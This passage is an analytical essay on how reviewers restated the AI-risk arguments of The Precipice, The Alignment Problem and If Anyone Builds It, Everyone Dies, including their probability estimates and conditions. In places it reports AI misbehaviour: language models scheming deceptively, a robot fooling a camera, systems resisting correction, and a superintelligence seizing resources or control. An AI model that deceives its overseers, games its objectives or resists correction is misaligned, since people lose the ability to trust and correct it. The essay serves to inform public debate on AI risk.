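The rows add up to about 19%, which is closer to one in five than one in six. Adding them overstates the total risk because humanity can lose its potential only once. For example, the table puts AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at 3.3%. If the two are independent, there is a 0.3% chance that both would strike in the same century, and addition counts that chance twice. The chance of at least one is therefore 13%, not 13.3%. The same calculation for the whole table gives about 17.8%.

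The total is lower still if the risks are correlated. A world whose governments ignore warnings about AI may well ignore warnings about laboratories too, so more of the catastrophes would occur in the same worlds. If every other catastrophe happened only in worlds where AI would have caused one anyway, the total would be 10%. Ord's 16.7% is within this range. Wiblin was slightly wrong to tell listeners that the risks add up to one in six, but his error is tiny compared with Ord's factor-of-three uncertainty.

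On these figures, AI accounts for 10 of the 16.7 percentage points, or three-fifths of the total risk. Removing AI from the table and combining the remaining risks as if they were independent leaves just under 9%, or about half the total. A reviewer who reports the one in six without mentioning AI therefore omits the source of about half or more of the risk.

### Extinction in place of existential catastrophe

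In *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, his review of the book for the Spectator, Chivers (2020) first accurately defined existential risks as risks that all of us will die, or at least that our future will be "irrevocably lessened". By the end of the review he had dropped the second half of this definition. He reported that Ord was cautiously optimistic about our survival, but estimated a chance of about one in six that we won't survive.

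This makes Ord's claim stronger than it was. His one in six also covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, so if either has any chance of happening, extinction must be less likely than one in six. Ord didn't say how the total divides. If, for illustration, people survived in a permanent collapse or dystopia in a quarter of the cases, the chance of extinction would be one in eight. A blogger who reviewed the book also treated existential catastrophe as extinction, and reported a five in six chance that the human race will survive until 2120. On Ord's definitions, that chance should be higher.

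Chivers's readers could at least recover the right meaning from his earlier definition. But a member of an effective-altruism book club opened a review on the movement's forum by stating that Ord rates the probability of human extinction in the next century as one in six, and never corrected this. The error is serious because it changes the outcome Ord was estimating. The reviewer also wrote that the one in six assumes "radical collective action", and that without it the risk would be one in three. The one in three is right, but Ord thought that really determined action could remove nearly all the risk. Someone who believed this review would conclude that humanity's best efforts would still leave odds of one in six, which is a much gloomier message than Ord's and gives readers less reason to make the effort.

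In 2024 a philosopher reviewing the book for an academic journal defined an existential catastrophe too narrowly, as the complete annihilation of intelligent life. Expertise and goodwill don't seem to prevent this mistake. Wiblin and colleagues admired the book, yet even with Ord present, Wiblin introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction. Ord replied that the one in six was the chance that humanity fails to get through the century "with our potential intact", whether through extinction or an irrevocable collapse.

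The correct term is short enough for a headline. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020) pairs the right number with the right event, and the full headline also gives the 100-year period. Although the headline is accurate, a reader unfamiliar with the phrase "existential catastrophe" might still take it to mean extinction.

The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe matters most for AI, where Ord's central fear is a loss of control that people might survive. A reader told that Ord gives AI a one in ten chance of killing everyone could object that a machine would have no reason to hunt down the last few thousand people. Even if that is true, Ord's estimate could stand, because leaving a few thousand survivors with no say in their future would already be an existential catastrophe.

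An academic philosopher who reported both figures accurately gave another reason to distinguish existential catastrophe from extinction. Some people think that creating a miserable life is bad but that creating a happy one isn't good in itself. They may see little wrong with a peaceful extinction, since it would prevent many miserable lives and wrong nobody by preventing happy ones, but a permanent dystopia would horrify them. The philosopher thought that dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of the other risks. If so, people with this view have good reason to worry about Ord's one-in-ten estimate, but they might ignore it if a reviewer calls it a chance of extinction.

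### The one in 20

Chivers gave only one probability for AI, and he attributed it to surveys of researchers, not to Ord. He wrote that the surveys suggest about a one in 20 chance of AI causing human extinction, and a line set apart from the text repeated this as something researchers "now believe".

The figure almost certainly comes from a 2016 survey of about 300 machine-learning researchers, which Ord discusses in the book. Half of them put the chance that the long-term impact of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" at 5% or more. Ord also gave this as one in twenty, but he described the outcome as extremely bad for humanity. Chivers treated extinction, which was only an example, as the whole category. He also dropped a condition, because the researchers were estimating what would follow if people built such AI, not the chance that people would build it and the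 result would be extremely bad. And a median is weak evidence of what researchers believe, since up to half of those who answered gave a lower figure.

Chivers attributed the one in 20 to researchers, so he did not misquote Ord. But he never mentioned Ord's one in ten for AI or said that AI was the largest risk in the book. Someone who read only his review would probably think that AI accounts for about 5 of Ord's 17 percentage points, when it accounts for 10.

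His account of why AI might be dangerous was much better. He explained that Ord worries about very competent machines finding solutions that satisfy the letter of an instruction but not its spirit, rather than about machines becoming conscious or rebelling. That is a fair one-sentence summary, and it avoids the errors about malice that several reviews of Russell made.

### Reviewing the book in 2020

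*The Precipice* came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, as Covid-19 was closing both countries. The pandemic affected how people heard about the book. According to Wiblin and colleagues, an extract about diseases like Covid-19 was the most-read article on the Guardian's American site on launch day. Wiblin suggested that listeners to his interview with Ord might want to skip to the part about biological threats. Ord could not tour, and his publicist asked at least one blogger to help spread the word while newspapers were busy with other things.

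Australian Book Review's *Defending the far future* starts with disease rather than AI. It opens by remarking how strange it is to read a book about risk at such a time, "especially one in which the risk of a pandemic is a central concern". The opening paragraphs describe the book as being about the extinction of the species, and mention "rogue artificial intelligences" once, after climate change, among the new threats from technology. Non-subscribers can read only these paragraphs, which don't show how the full review treated AI, but a casual reader would have learned from them that pandemics are central to the book and that AI is one of several threats.

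David Atkinson, an assistant bishop, didn't mention Covid in his October 2020 review of *The Precipice* for the Church Times, but he still gave AI only one clause, about uncontrollable systems "unaligned with any human values". The word "any" overstates Ord's argument, which works even if a powerful system's goals miss only some of what people care about. Otherwise the clause is a fair summary, given how little of the book is about AI.

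Atkinson gave neither the one in six nor the one in ten. He reported that Ord thinks the main human-made risks are 1,000 times more likely to cause extinction than natural ones. That ratio is about right for the combined risks, but readers can't work out the figures from it, because Atkinson described the natural risks only as "very small", and a thousand times a very small chance may still be very small. He also praised the book's "carefully computed risks based on up-to-date science". That description fits the asteroid estimates but not the one in ten, which nobody computed from scientific data. Ord had put his own guesses in a separate table partly so that readers wouldn't think they were computed that way.

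The New York Review of Books published the fullest account of the AI argument in a general magazine in February 2021. The review doesn't mention Covid either, though it appeared nearly a year into the pandemic. It explains why any goal people write down for a machine will fall short of what they want, and why the machine might resist correction. It also quotes Ord's concession that his case for AI risk is the most speculative he makes for any major risk. The review gives both probabilities, and a footnote infers that, "as far as I can tell", the one in ten must be 50% multiplied by one in five, the same calculation Ord had given Wiblin.

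The reviewer is slightly less careful in the main text than in the footnote, writing that leading researchers take the danger so seriously that Ord puts it at one in ten. This makes the figure sound like theirs. Researchers supplied the 50%, but the one in five was Ord's own judgement. The reviewer also compares Ord's one in six with the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1980 estimate of a 60% chance of human extinction within a century. Ord is more optimistic than Sagan, but it is unclear by how much, because they were estimating different things.

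The reviewer's main objection to Ord concerned how much people today should sacrifice for the future. If the risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect to last about six more centuries. Halving the risk would double that to twelve, and cutting it to the natural level of one in 10,000 would give humanity 10,000 centuries. So the more people spend on safety, the more future there is to protect and the more they ought to spend. The reviewer thought this logic would make people alive today "moral slaves" to people who might exist millions of years from now. Because the review says that Ord did not draw this conclusion himself, it is an inference readers can check rather than a distortion. Ord's own proposal was modest, that the world spend at least as much on protecting its future as it spends on ice cream.

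These reviews don't support the idea that reviewers wrote less about AI because of the pandemic. How much each reviewer wrote about AI seems to have depended more on how much space they had. But the published reviews can't show how many others never appeared because editors had other news to print.

### Fodor's much lower estimates

James Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* gives one of the most detailed restatements, even though it argues that the risk from AI is about 200 times smaller than Ord thinks. It quotes the book at length, with page numbers, and reports both figures as probabilities of existential catastrophe.

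He began by explaining that the size of the number matters because Ord's thesis, that humanity is passing through a short and uniquely dangerous period, requires the risk to be high. At one in six per century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries. At one in a hundred, it would have about a 90% chance, and the dangerous period would not have to be short. Ord accepted this, telling Wiblin and colleagues that with a 1% risk the period could perhaps last a very long time. A much lower estimate therefore undermines the book's argument as well as its table.

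Fodor divided the AI catastrophe into four steps:

1. Within a century, people develop AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything (50%).
2. It becomes able to take power from humanity (10%).
3. It has a reason to do so (10%).
4. It wipes humanity out, or keeps control permanently in a way that greatly reduces humanity's potential (10%).

Multiplied together, Fodor's estimates give a one in 2,000 chance of catastrophe. Fodor and Ord agree on the chance that people will build such a machine and differ only on the chance that catastrophe follows, which Ord puts at 20% and Fodor at 0.1%.

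Fodor gave arguments for each low figure. On power, he pointed out that Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation, and that they rose by taking over institutions others had built. An AI without a body might struggle to inspire the same loyalty and fear. On motive, he thought Ord had assumed the machine would maximise a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. He also thought a superintelligent ruler might change its values over time, so a bad start need not last for ever. He doubted that the deep learning of the time could lead to general intelligence at all, partly because each system worked only on its own task, an objection that later language models have weakened.

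Fodor's estimate depends heavily on the 10% probability he assigned to "unlikely", which he used three times. If he had used 30% instead, the result would have been about one in 74, or 27 times higher. He warned that nobody should take his numbers very seriously and offered them mainly to show how far his view was from Ord's.

Fodor's restatement isn't perfect. He complained that Ord didn't explain how he reached his estimates, but the book does give a rough explanation for AI, starting from the experts' one in two. It doesn't argue for the second factor, and a complaint limited to that would have been fair. Fodor also took Ord to assume that intelligence alone brings power, but Ord was imagining a system that surpasses people in almost every domain, presumably including persuasion and organisation.

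Fodor's figures for engineered pandemics have a larger problem. He put the risk at one in 500,000 and calculated that Ord's one in 30 was roughly 10,000 times higher (it is nearer 17,000). But Fodor was estimating only extinction, reasoning that a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to leave fewer than the 7,000 or so needed for the species to recover. Ord's figure also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, which could happen with far more survivors. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing two different risks, which even a reader as careful as Fodor did not keep separate. His calculation for AI used the wider definition throughout, so the factor of 200 is a fair comparison.

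Behind their different estimates, Fodor and Ord disagree about where to start when hard evidence is scarce, and readers can side with either without misunderstanding the other. Fodor stressed that people have a very long record of wrongly predicting the end of the world, so such claims deserve scepticism until they are well supported. Ord rejected starting from a tiny probability and raising it only for hard evidence. He preferred to start from an overall impression and adjust it. He also wrote that an estimate of one in 100 for AI risk would not be so far from his own, since it would still make the risk a global priority. Fodor's estimate of one in 2,000 is well below that.

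### What Ord has said since

Ord revisited his estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He said that he had rounded the numbers, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of them had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

Ord had some good news on AI. The book had concentrated on agents that pursue a goal against all opposition, like the game-playing programs of the late 2010s. The leading systems were now language models, which are not agents by nature, so he thought that scenario no longer applied directly. These models had also been trained on enormous amounts of human writing about right and wrong, which changed the problem from teaching machines about human values to making them care. But the largest technology companies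 had begun to race one another, and he feared this would push laboratories into riskier releases. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, faster than he had expected.

The talk is also relevant to the gap between one in three and one in six, which depends on people responding to warnings such as Covid-19. Ord said that he had expected a common threat to unite people, but that the unity lasted only a few months and spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointingly weak. That evidence might justify moving the pandemic estimate some way back towards the business-as-usual figure. The response to AI was more encouraging, which may be why he left the overall picture mixed.

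Part of the good news about AI did not last. According to the published summary of the November 2025 podcast episode *Toby Ord* (2025), Ord said that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the game-playing programs, had led language models to begin seeking goals and even scheming deceptively. That brings them closer to the agents he had worried about in 2020, though the summary includes no new probability.

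## The Alignment Problem (2020): whether reviewers reported the long-term risk

Unlike Ord, Christian gave reviewers no number to quote and hardly any explicit thesis. He preferred to tell stories and let readers reach the conclusion themselves. Reviewers could therefore leave the long-term danger out of their accounts of *The Alignment Problem* without misquoting it, and several did. Whether those reviews were misleading depends on how much the book warns of that danger.

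### Three parts, and little space for catastrophe

Christian divided the book into three parts of three chapters each. The first, "Prophecy", is about systems that make predictions from data. It discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In a passage that SuperSummary reproduces, Christian reports that COMPAS was right 61% of the time for both Black and white defendants, but that it erred in opposite directions for the two groups. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating and then not reoffend.

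This part also covers systems whose workings nobody can read. Researchers training a model on hospital records found it had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk and could be sent home. The pattern was real, but only because doctors rushed such patients into intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers spotted the mistake because this model stated its rules in words. They realised that the neural network they had trained for the same task must have learned the same rule in a form they couldn't see.

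The second part, "Agency", is about reinforcement learning. Christian tells much of its history through psychology, including B. F. Skinner's attempt to teach a pigeon to bowl, which worked only after he began rewarding anything that looked slightly like a swipe at the ball. The third part, "Normativity", is about how a machine could learn what people value. It could imitate them, infer their aims from their behaviour, or, as Russell proposes, stay uncertain about what they want.

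The Alignment Problem has no part devoted to the long-term risk. It covers the risk most in "Normativity", in the discussion of whether people could switch off a very capable machine. Wiblin, who interviewed both Christian and Ord, pointed out to Christian that the book has only a few short mentions of the possibility that an AI could deliberately deceive people. The conclusion opens with a badly placed thermostat. According to SuperSummary, it was in a colder room than the one where Christian was trying to sleep on Christmas Eve, so he woke up sweating.

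Christian connected the small failures to the large ones by attributing both to the same cause. In the introduction he wrote that machine-learning systems are becoming more pervasive and more powerful, and he called the gap between instruction and intention a possible "catastrophic divergence". He was more explicit in *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published for 80,000 Hours five months after the book. He said that a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion were "kind of the same project", because in both cases people are trying to make a system do what they want. When he first suggested this to researchers, about half disagreed.

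### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Christian's discussion of arrest data illustrates both concerns. The designers of a risk-assessment tool want to predict who will commit a crime, but they can't observe every crime, so they train the tool on arrests. A criminal who never gets caught then counts as low-risk, and the tool recommends releasing similar people. Someone whom police stop constantly or a court wrongly convicts counts as high-risk, and the tool recommends detaining similar people. If police also use such predictions to decide where to patrol, they will make more arrests in the places they watch most, and those arrests will seem to confirm the predictions.

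On the near-term reading, this is a story about injustice, in which people lose their freedom because a program learned from the wrong data, and communities that police already watch closely are hurt most.

For a reader worried about the long term, the same story is about a system that pursues a measurable substitute for what people want and changes the world until the substitute looks correct. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he meant this in the book's closing pages, where he wrote that humanity risks losing control to models of the world in general, not specifically to AI. His example was a self-driving car that has no concept of jaywalking and so kills jaywalkers, until nobody jaywalks and the car's model becomes accurate.

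Another of the book's examples shows why the problem would get worse as systems become more capable, which arrest data can't show. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, reproduces the passage in his summary of the book. It describes a simulated world that the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman filled with evolving creatures. The creatures inherited a liking for trees, where they could hide from predators, and at first this kept them alive. But each creature also learned during its lifetime, with this liking as its reward, and the better it became at staying near trees, the less often it left to find food, until it starved. Evolution did not correct the fault because the creatures had usually reproduced by then.

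The two examples support the mechanism of the long-term argument, but they don't show how likely a system is to become powerful enough to endanger everybody, or that people would be unable to stop it. A court, for instance, can abandon a bad risk-assessment tool.

### What reviewers said the book was about

The reviews fall roughly into those for the general public and those by people who already worried about advanced AI. Kirkus and Publishers Weekly ran short notices of *The Alignment Problem*, the kind that booksellers and librarians rely on. The full title of *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review on Hofstra University's website, includes a question about the future of jobs. Among the specialists, Shah summarised the book for alignment researchers the week it was published. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced it in *Brian Christian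 Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020). A contributor called lsusr wrote *Book Review: The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian* for LessWrong, which paid for it, and the blog Bayesian Investor reviewed the book in April 2021.

| Restatement | What the book is mainly about | Long-term danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kirkus | Bias and reliability | Left out |
| Publishers Weekly | Bias, and the researchers tackling it | Only a mention of "safety" |
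| *Artificial Intelligence* | Trusting models too much | Kept in general terms |
| CHAI | Technical AI safety | Implied |
| Shah | The link, described through research problems | No catastrophe mentioned |
| lsusr | The link, leading up to superintelligence | Kept and enlarged |
| Bayesian Investor | The link | Kept, with Christian's own view unclear |

Kirkus's review contains nothing about catastrophe. About half of it covers biased software: word associations, photo labels, criminal sentencing and film calibrated for white skin. The reviewer got one example slightly wrong. Some language software represents words as numbers, so a researcher can take "doctor", subtract "man", add "woman" and get "nurse", but Kirkus printed the first two terms in the wrong order. The rest of the review covers how children learn, self-driving cars and Christian's suggestion that machines might infer people's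 values by watching them.

Publishers Weekly also led with facial recognition and risk assessment. Its reviewer then quoted Christian as saying that "our ultimate conclusions need not be grim", and mentioned a new group of computer scientists working on the "ethics and safety" of machine learning. That phrase covers both of Christian's subjects, but a reader new to the field would have no reason to notice that they differ. Blinkist, which sells condensed versions of books, reduced this one to two key ideas and headed the first "AI is often racist". Bias takes up much of the book's first third, so making it one of the two ideas exaggerates its share.

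The Hofstra reviewer's summary was the closest to the book's ending. It says Christian thinks that our models of the world and of ourselves may be improving, but that we are "not ready to entrust our fates to them", or to the AI systems that use them. This keeps the point about models in general, which most of the other reviewers missed, and is no more alarming than the original.

Two of the most prominent reviews are harder to classify. Virginia Dignum reviewed the book for *Nature* in May 2021 and compared it favourably with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which is about the industry's present harm to workers and the environment. The comparison is slight evidence that Dignum was thinking about present harms. The line from her review quoted on Christian's page for the book praises only his research and prose. David Shaywitz's review in the Wall Street Journal had the headline "When Machines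 Miss the Point", which could equally refer to a biased hiring program or a superintelligence.

Christian's page also shows how readily people found their own subject in the book. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, about unfair algorithms, praised it as a survey of the "AI fairness" community. James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, about the danger of superintelligence, praised it for explaining how to govern AI safely. In a longer version of his endorsement on the bookseller Abbey's page, he asked how to build machines that improve our lives "rather than complicate or even destroy them". Both described the book's contents accurately, and publishers choose endorsements to attract different buyers.

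Promotional wording can also be mistaken for a reader's judgement. Polhemus (2020), in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, a notice from Christian's old university, asked what "ethical and even existential risks" emerge. The similarity to the publisher's "potentially existential risks" suggests that Polhemus was working from the cover copy. Polhemus also replaced the hedge "potentially" with the mildly emphatic "even".

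### When leaving something out changes the claim

One way to test whether an omission distorts a book is to ask what a reader would have to unlearn after finding out what was left out. Someone who had read only the Kirkus review and then learned that Christian also discusses threats to humanity would have to broaden their idea of the subject, but not unlearn anything the review had said about bias.

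They would, however, have to revise their idea of the cause. Kirkus's reviewer explained the failures by writing that the algorithm "is returning human biases". Christian explains many of the cases in his first part that way, but bias doesn't account for the creatures that starved among the trees, or for another of his favourite stories, about a program learning to ride a virtual bicycle. Its Danish programmers awarded points for moving towards a destination and forgot to deduct any for moving away, so it rode in circles. Readers who think AI goes wrong because it copies prejudiced people may conclude that unprejudiced data would solve the problem, but Christian's broader point is that people have trouble specifying what they want. Kirkus therefore gave an incomplete cause, which is a real fault but not a serious distortion.

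CHAI instead left out the chapters on race, gender and criminal justice. It described the book as a chronicle of the growth of "technical AI safety" and listed its own researchers among those who appear in it. CHAI had an interest in describing the book this way, since safety is its field and Christian was an affiliate.

Specialists also added to what the book said. Shah wrote that the links between the middle chapters and alignment research "aren't always explicit", but that a knowledgeable reader could connect the chapters to familiar worries about badly chosen objectives and about goals that training produces by accident. He presented the tree-loving creatures as an example of accidental goals. That is a fair use of the story, and Shah acknowledged that readers need background knowledge to make such connections. A newcomer might read the same chapter as a curious piece of computing history.

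lsusr went further, calling the material on animal learning "just setup" for the book's thesis, which was what happens when people build efficient reinforcement learning into a powerful machine intelligence. This turns one destination of the book into its whole purpose. lsusr also ended by imagining that success would bring "God to a godless universe", a reward much grander than anything in Christian's hopeful but sober conclusion. Yet the reviewer had no wish to flatter the book. lsusr had expected vague arguments about superintelligence, searched page after page for errors, and kept finding that Christian dealt with each apparent omission a few pages later.

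A reviewer can discuss a subject that a book barely covers without misleading readers by telling them so. In *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem*, the Lieber Institute at West Point applied the book to autonomous weapons but told readers that Christian had largely avoided them, apart from a brief mention of "killer robots" in chapter nine.

### Did they drop a warning?

Christian told Wiblin and Harris that he had deliberately put bias first, as "an on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone of machines with general intelligence. Readers would begin with someone jailed because a program learned from the wrong data, and then see how "that sort of thing but worse" was on the way. By this account, reviewers in the general press who discussed only bias left out the larger risks it was meant to introduce.

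The interview isn't a neutral record of those intentions, because Christian was speaking after publication to an audience that cared about existential risk, and Wiblin had skipped the first third of the book on the grounds that listeners would know about those problems from the news. But Christian made the on-ramp remark unprompted, and it fits the order of the chapters. Bayesian Investor described much the same design in a review that said Christian nudges readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are "the tip of an iceberg". The review appeared about six weeks after the interview, so it may not be independent confirmation.

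In the reviewers' defence, the book's warning is mild. Its most alarming line, which Bayesian Investor quotes, is that "this is literally how the world will end" if people are not careful enough. Christian attributes that belief to "a growing chorus within the AI community" and doesn't say whether he shares it. Bayesian Investor found it hard to tell how serious Christian thought the threat was. None of these reviewers presented the line as Christian's own prediction, which would have badly misrepresented his confidence.

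Christian's views in the interview were also milder than those of many people he had written about. He was more hopeful than not, though he agreed that the outcome was "touch and go". He and Wiblin associated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, with the view that AI might improve very suddenly and that nobody could make current methods safe. Christian rejected that view. He expected gradual progress and thought people were so far managing to align the systems they had. He also expected a long period in which machines bluffed before they learned to lie, like a robot that was supposed to move an object to a certain place and instead moved it to where it looked right to the camera. But he thought the stakes were so high that he wanted several hundred people working on the institute's worries instead of its 20 or 30 staff.

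Shah had every reason to notice a warning about catastrophe, but his summary lists the biased systems, the faulty rewards and the methods for learning human preferences without mentioning disaster for humanity. He may have left it out because his readers already knew about the possibility. Even so, if a specialist could summarise the book fairly without its most frightening sentence, a reviewer with 250 words can hardly be blamed for omitting it.

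The defence is mostly right about the book's emphasis, but it doesn't excuse reviewers for omitting the link between present failures and long-term risk. Christian was cautious about how likely a catastrophe was, but not about whether a biased parole tool and a dangerous superhuman machine could fail for the same reason. He started with that hunch, although about half the researchers he tried it on disagreed, and a reviewer could have stated it in one sentence without predicting a catastrophe. It was easy to miss because, as he told Wiblin and Harris, he had hoped to persuade people "by osmosis", and a reviewer working to a deadline is more likely to report a claim that the author states explicitly.

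## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025): how newspapers and magazines restated it

Unlike Christian, who hoped his readers would absorb his warning gradually, Yudkowsky and Soares put theirs in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where reviewers could hardly miss it. The reviewers' most common mistake was to drop the "if" and restate a conditional warning as a prediction that everyone will die.

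### The thesis, part by part

The book states its thesis in one sentence, which the authors' institute, MIRI (2025), reprinted in an appeal for donations. The thesis is that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. It therefore depends on three conditions, which concern the building of superintelligence, the methods used and how well people understand AI. The thesis does not cover whether or when anyone will build superintelligence under these conditions.

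Readers can easily overlook the part of the book's claim about methods, but the authors don't oppose superintelligence for ever. The reviewer for the magazine Arc reports that they think a safe superintelligence would ultimately be desirable, and that more intelligent descendants of ours might somehow work out how to build it. In the reviewer's view, the authors play this down in the book because they want a broad coalition against the present race.

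The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts with how companies make AI, which the book describes as "grown, not crafted". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model consists mainly of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the model performs well. Nobody chooses those numbers individually or can tell what they do by looking at them. When a chatbot threatened a New York Times reporter, its developers had no faulty line to correct.

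Training also favours systems that pursue goals, because they get better results on many tasks, but it doesn't let the developers choose those goals. The book draws an analogy with evolution. *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, a roundup of early reactions on LessWrong, quotes Robin Hanson's summary of it. Someone who knew only that natural selection had shaped humans would have struggled to predict that they would like sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value, or sex with contraception. In the same way, an AI could do what its trainers want during training but pursue quite different goals once it is far more powerful.

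A superintelligence with goals of this kind would want energy and materials to pursue them. People depend on the same resources, so human extinction would be a side effect and wouldn't require any hatred of people. The authors don't claim to know how it would happen. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compares their position in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to knowing that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water without being able to follow the individual molecules. He also gives one of the most exact short restatements of the thesis, keeping both the "if" and the words "anything like today's methods".

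Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that humanity would die out if anyone built superintelligent AI. According to the LessWrong roundup, they put humanity's chance of survival in that case at about 0.5% to 2%. The closest equivalent in *The Precipice* is Ord's 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, so their probability of disaster is about five times his.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international halt. They want treaties against research that could lead to superintelligence, and legal limits on how many specialised chips anyone may link together. They might allow an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Directly after stating their thesis, they also say that the situation "is not hopeless", because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's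 website when the book came out.

### The launch and the two subtitles

The book came out in the United States on 16 September 2025 and in Britain two days later. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, MIRI urged supporters to buy copies that week, since best-seller lists count advance orders and first-week sales together. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI says that interviews with the authors drew millions of views, and that the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

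Sales are a poor guide to how many people read the argument in the book's own words. David Karsten, who recommended the book but admitted he was biased, reminded other admirers that most of their conversations about it would be with people who hadn't read it. Many of those people would know the argument only from the press or the cover.

The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, states the outcome, and "would" keeps it conditional. The British subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, states the book's position without mentioning deaths, which appear only in the main title. It is also slightly more exact, because "superhuman" could describe the chess program Stockfish, which is not dangerous. McLauchlan used the British subtitle in *Book of the Day*, a review for the New Zealand magazine The Listener.

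A third version appeared in Publishers Weekly, the American book-trade magazine. Its notice of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has "Will Kill Us All" in the subtitle instead of "Would Kill Us All", which turns the subtitle into a forecast. The publisher doesn't seem to have supplied the wrong word, since the book's NetGalley page, where reviewers could request advance copies, has "Would". The change was most likely a slip, because the notice itself states the condition correctly: the authors are certain that if people develop superintelligence, everyone will die.

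### Reason and the word "inevitably"

Near the beginning of *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a long and hostile review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, the reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these machines will inevitably kill everyone. The first belief is not part of their thesis, though the second is close to their view, differing by a percentage point or two in probability.

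The difference affects the estimated chance of extinction. Suppose someone fully accepts the book's argument and sees a 98% chance that everyone dies if a company builds superintelligence with present methods, but only a 50% chance that any company will. That person puts the chance of extinction by this route at 49%. If governments then agreed on a halt, that person might lower the figure to 5% without changing their mind about anything in the book. In Reason's version, superintelligence is certain to arrive, so the figure would be 98%.

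Reason's version is also easier to dismiss. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is possible would seem to have refuted the book, but could still fully agree with its conditional claim. The review's headline encourages this confusion, because "not coming to kill you" is a reply to a prediction. The treaty the book proposes would also be pointless if the machines were inevitable.

On a more generous reading, the reviewer meant that research would inevitably get there if nobody intervened. The authors come close to saying this. MIRI describes the leading companies as rushing towards superintelligence, and the publisher writes on NetGalley that the scramble has already "put us on the path to extinction", though it adds in the same sentence that it isn't too late to change course. But even on this reading, the reviewer seriously distorted the thesis by changing its condition, leaving out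 the restriction to current techniques and understanding. If engineers discovered a reliable way to choose a system's goals, and then built a superintelligence that harmed nobody, Reason's version of the thesis would be false, but the authors' version would not be refuted.

The reviewer restates the rest of the argument better than many friendlier reviewers do. He or she explains that developers grow AI systems through training and so can't fully specify the systems' goals, and describes the danger as an "indifferent optimizer" rather than a malicious one.

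The reviewer's main objections are real disagreements. One is that the authors define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and so assume from the start that any intelligent system will act. Google Maps predicts how long a journey will take but can't clear the traffic. The reviewer says that language models also only predict, and that companies add the parts that set goals and make plans, using traditional methods that engineers understand. This claim was already doubtful by November 2025, when Ord warned about goal-seeking language models.

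The reviewer also points out that markets predict and steer too, that nobody fully understands them, and that they have made people rich. This shows that people can benefit from something they don't fully understand or control. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a market consists of people trading and would stop without them, whereas the machine Yudkowsky and Soares fear could keep running without people.

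### How others handled the condition

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, made the same change in the Times Literary Supplement, although he took the danger much more seriously. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi quotes Marcus's summary of the book as three premises. The first is that superintelligence "will inevitably come", and the third is that people can stop the threat only by not building it. These contradict each other, because people can't decline to build something that will inevitably come. Zvi, who admires the book, replaced the first premise with the claim that superintelligence is a real possibility and could arrive soon.

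Marcus did not hold the stronger view himself. His list of points on which he agreed with the book included only that superintelligence "might come relatively soon". He summed up his advice in his newsletter post *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." The post's title keeps the condition "if anyone builds it", which he had dropped in his review.

The same change appears in Huntington's (2026) review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the medical journal *Family Medicine*. Huntington correctly told doctors that the book was not about current AI, but then wrote that superintelligence "is coming" because people are setting AI to develop more advanced AI.

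Publishers Weekly's reviewer kept the "if" but left out the condition that the superintelligence be built with current techniques. This makes the authors sound opposed to every possible superintelligence, which they are not. The omission is understandable, because the book's title also leaves out the condition, and companies are using current techniques for now.

Kirkus Reviews' review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the opposite fault from Reason's. The reviewer liked the book and found its arguments persuasive, but wrote that unless people act now to "contain" superintelligent systems, humanity "may not survive". The authors put the chance of survival at 2% or less, whereas "may not" could describe a one-in-ten risk. "Contain" suggests that the systems already exist and that people could safely confine them. The reviewer ends by urging readers to take control, shortly after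 quoting the authors' statement that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that does what they want. Someone who read only this review would think the authors much less certain than they are, and might expect better controls to be enough.

| Review | Attitude | Condition | Mechanism | Outcome and confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
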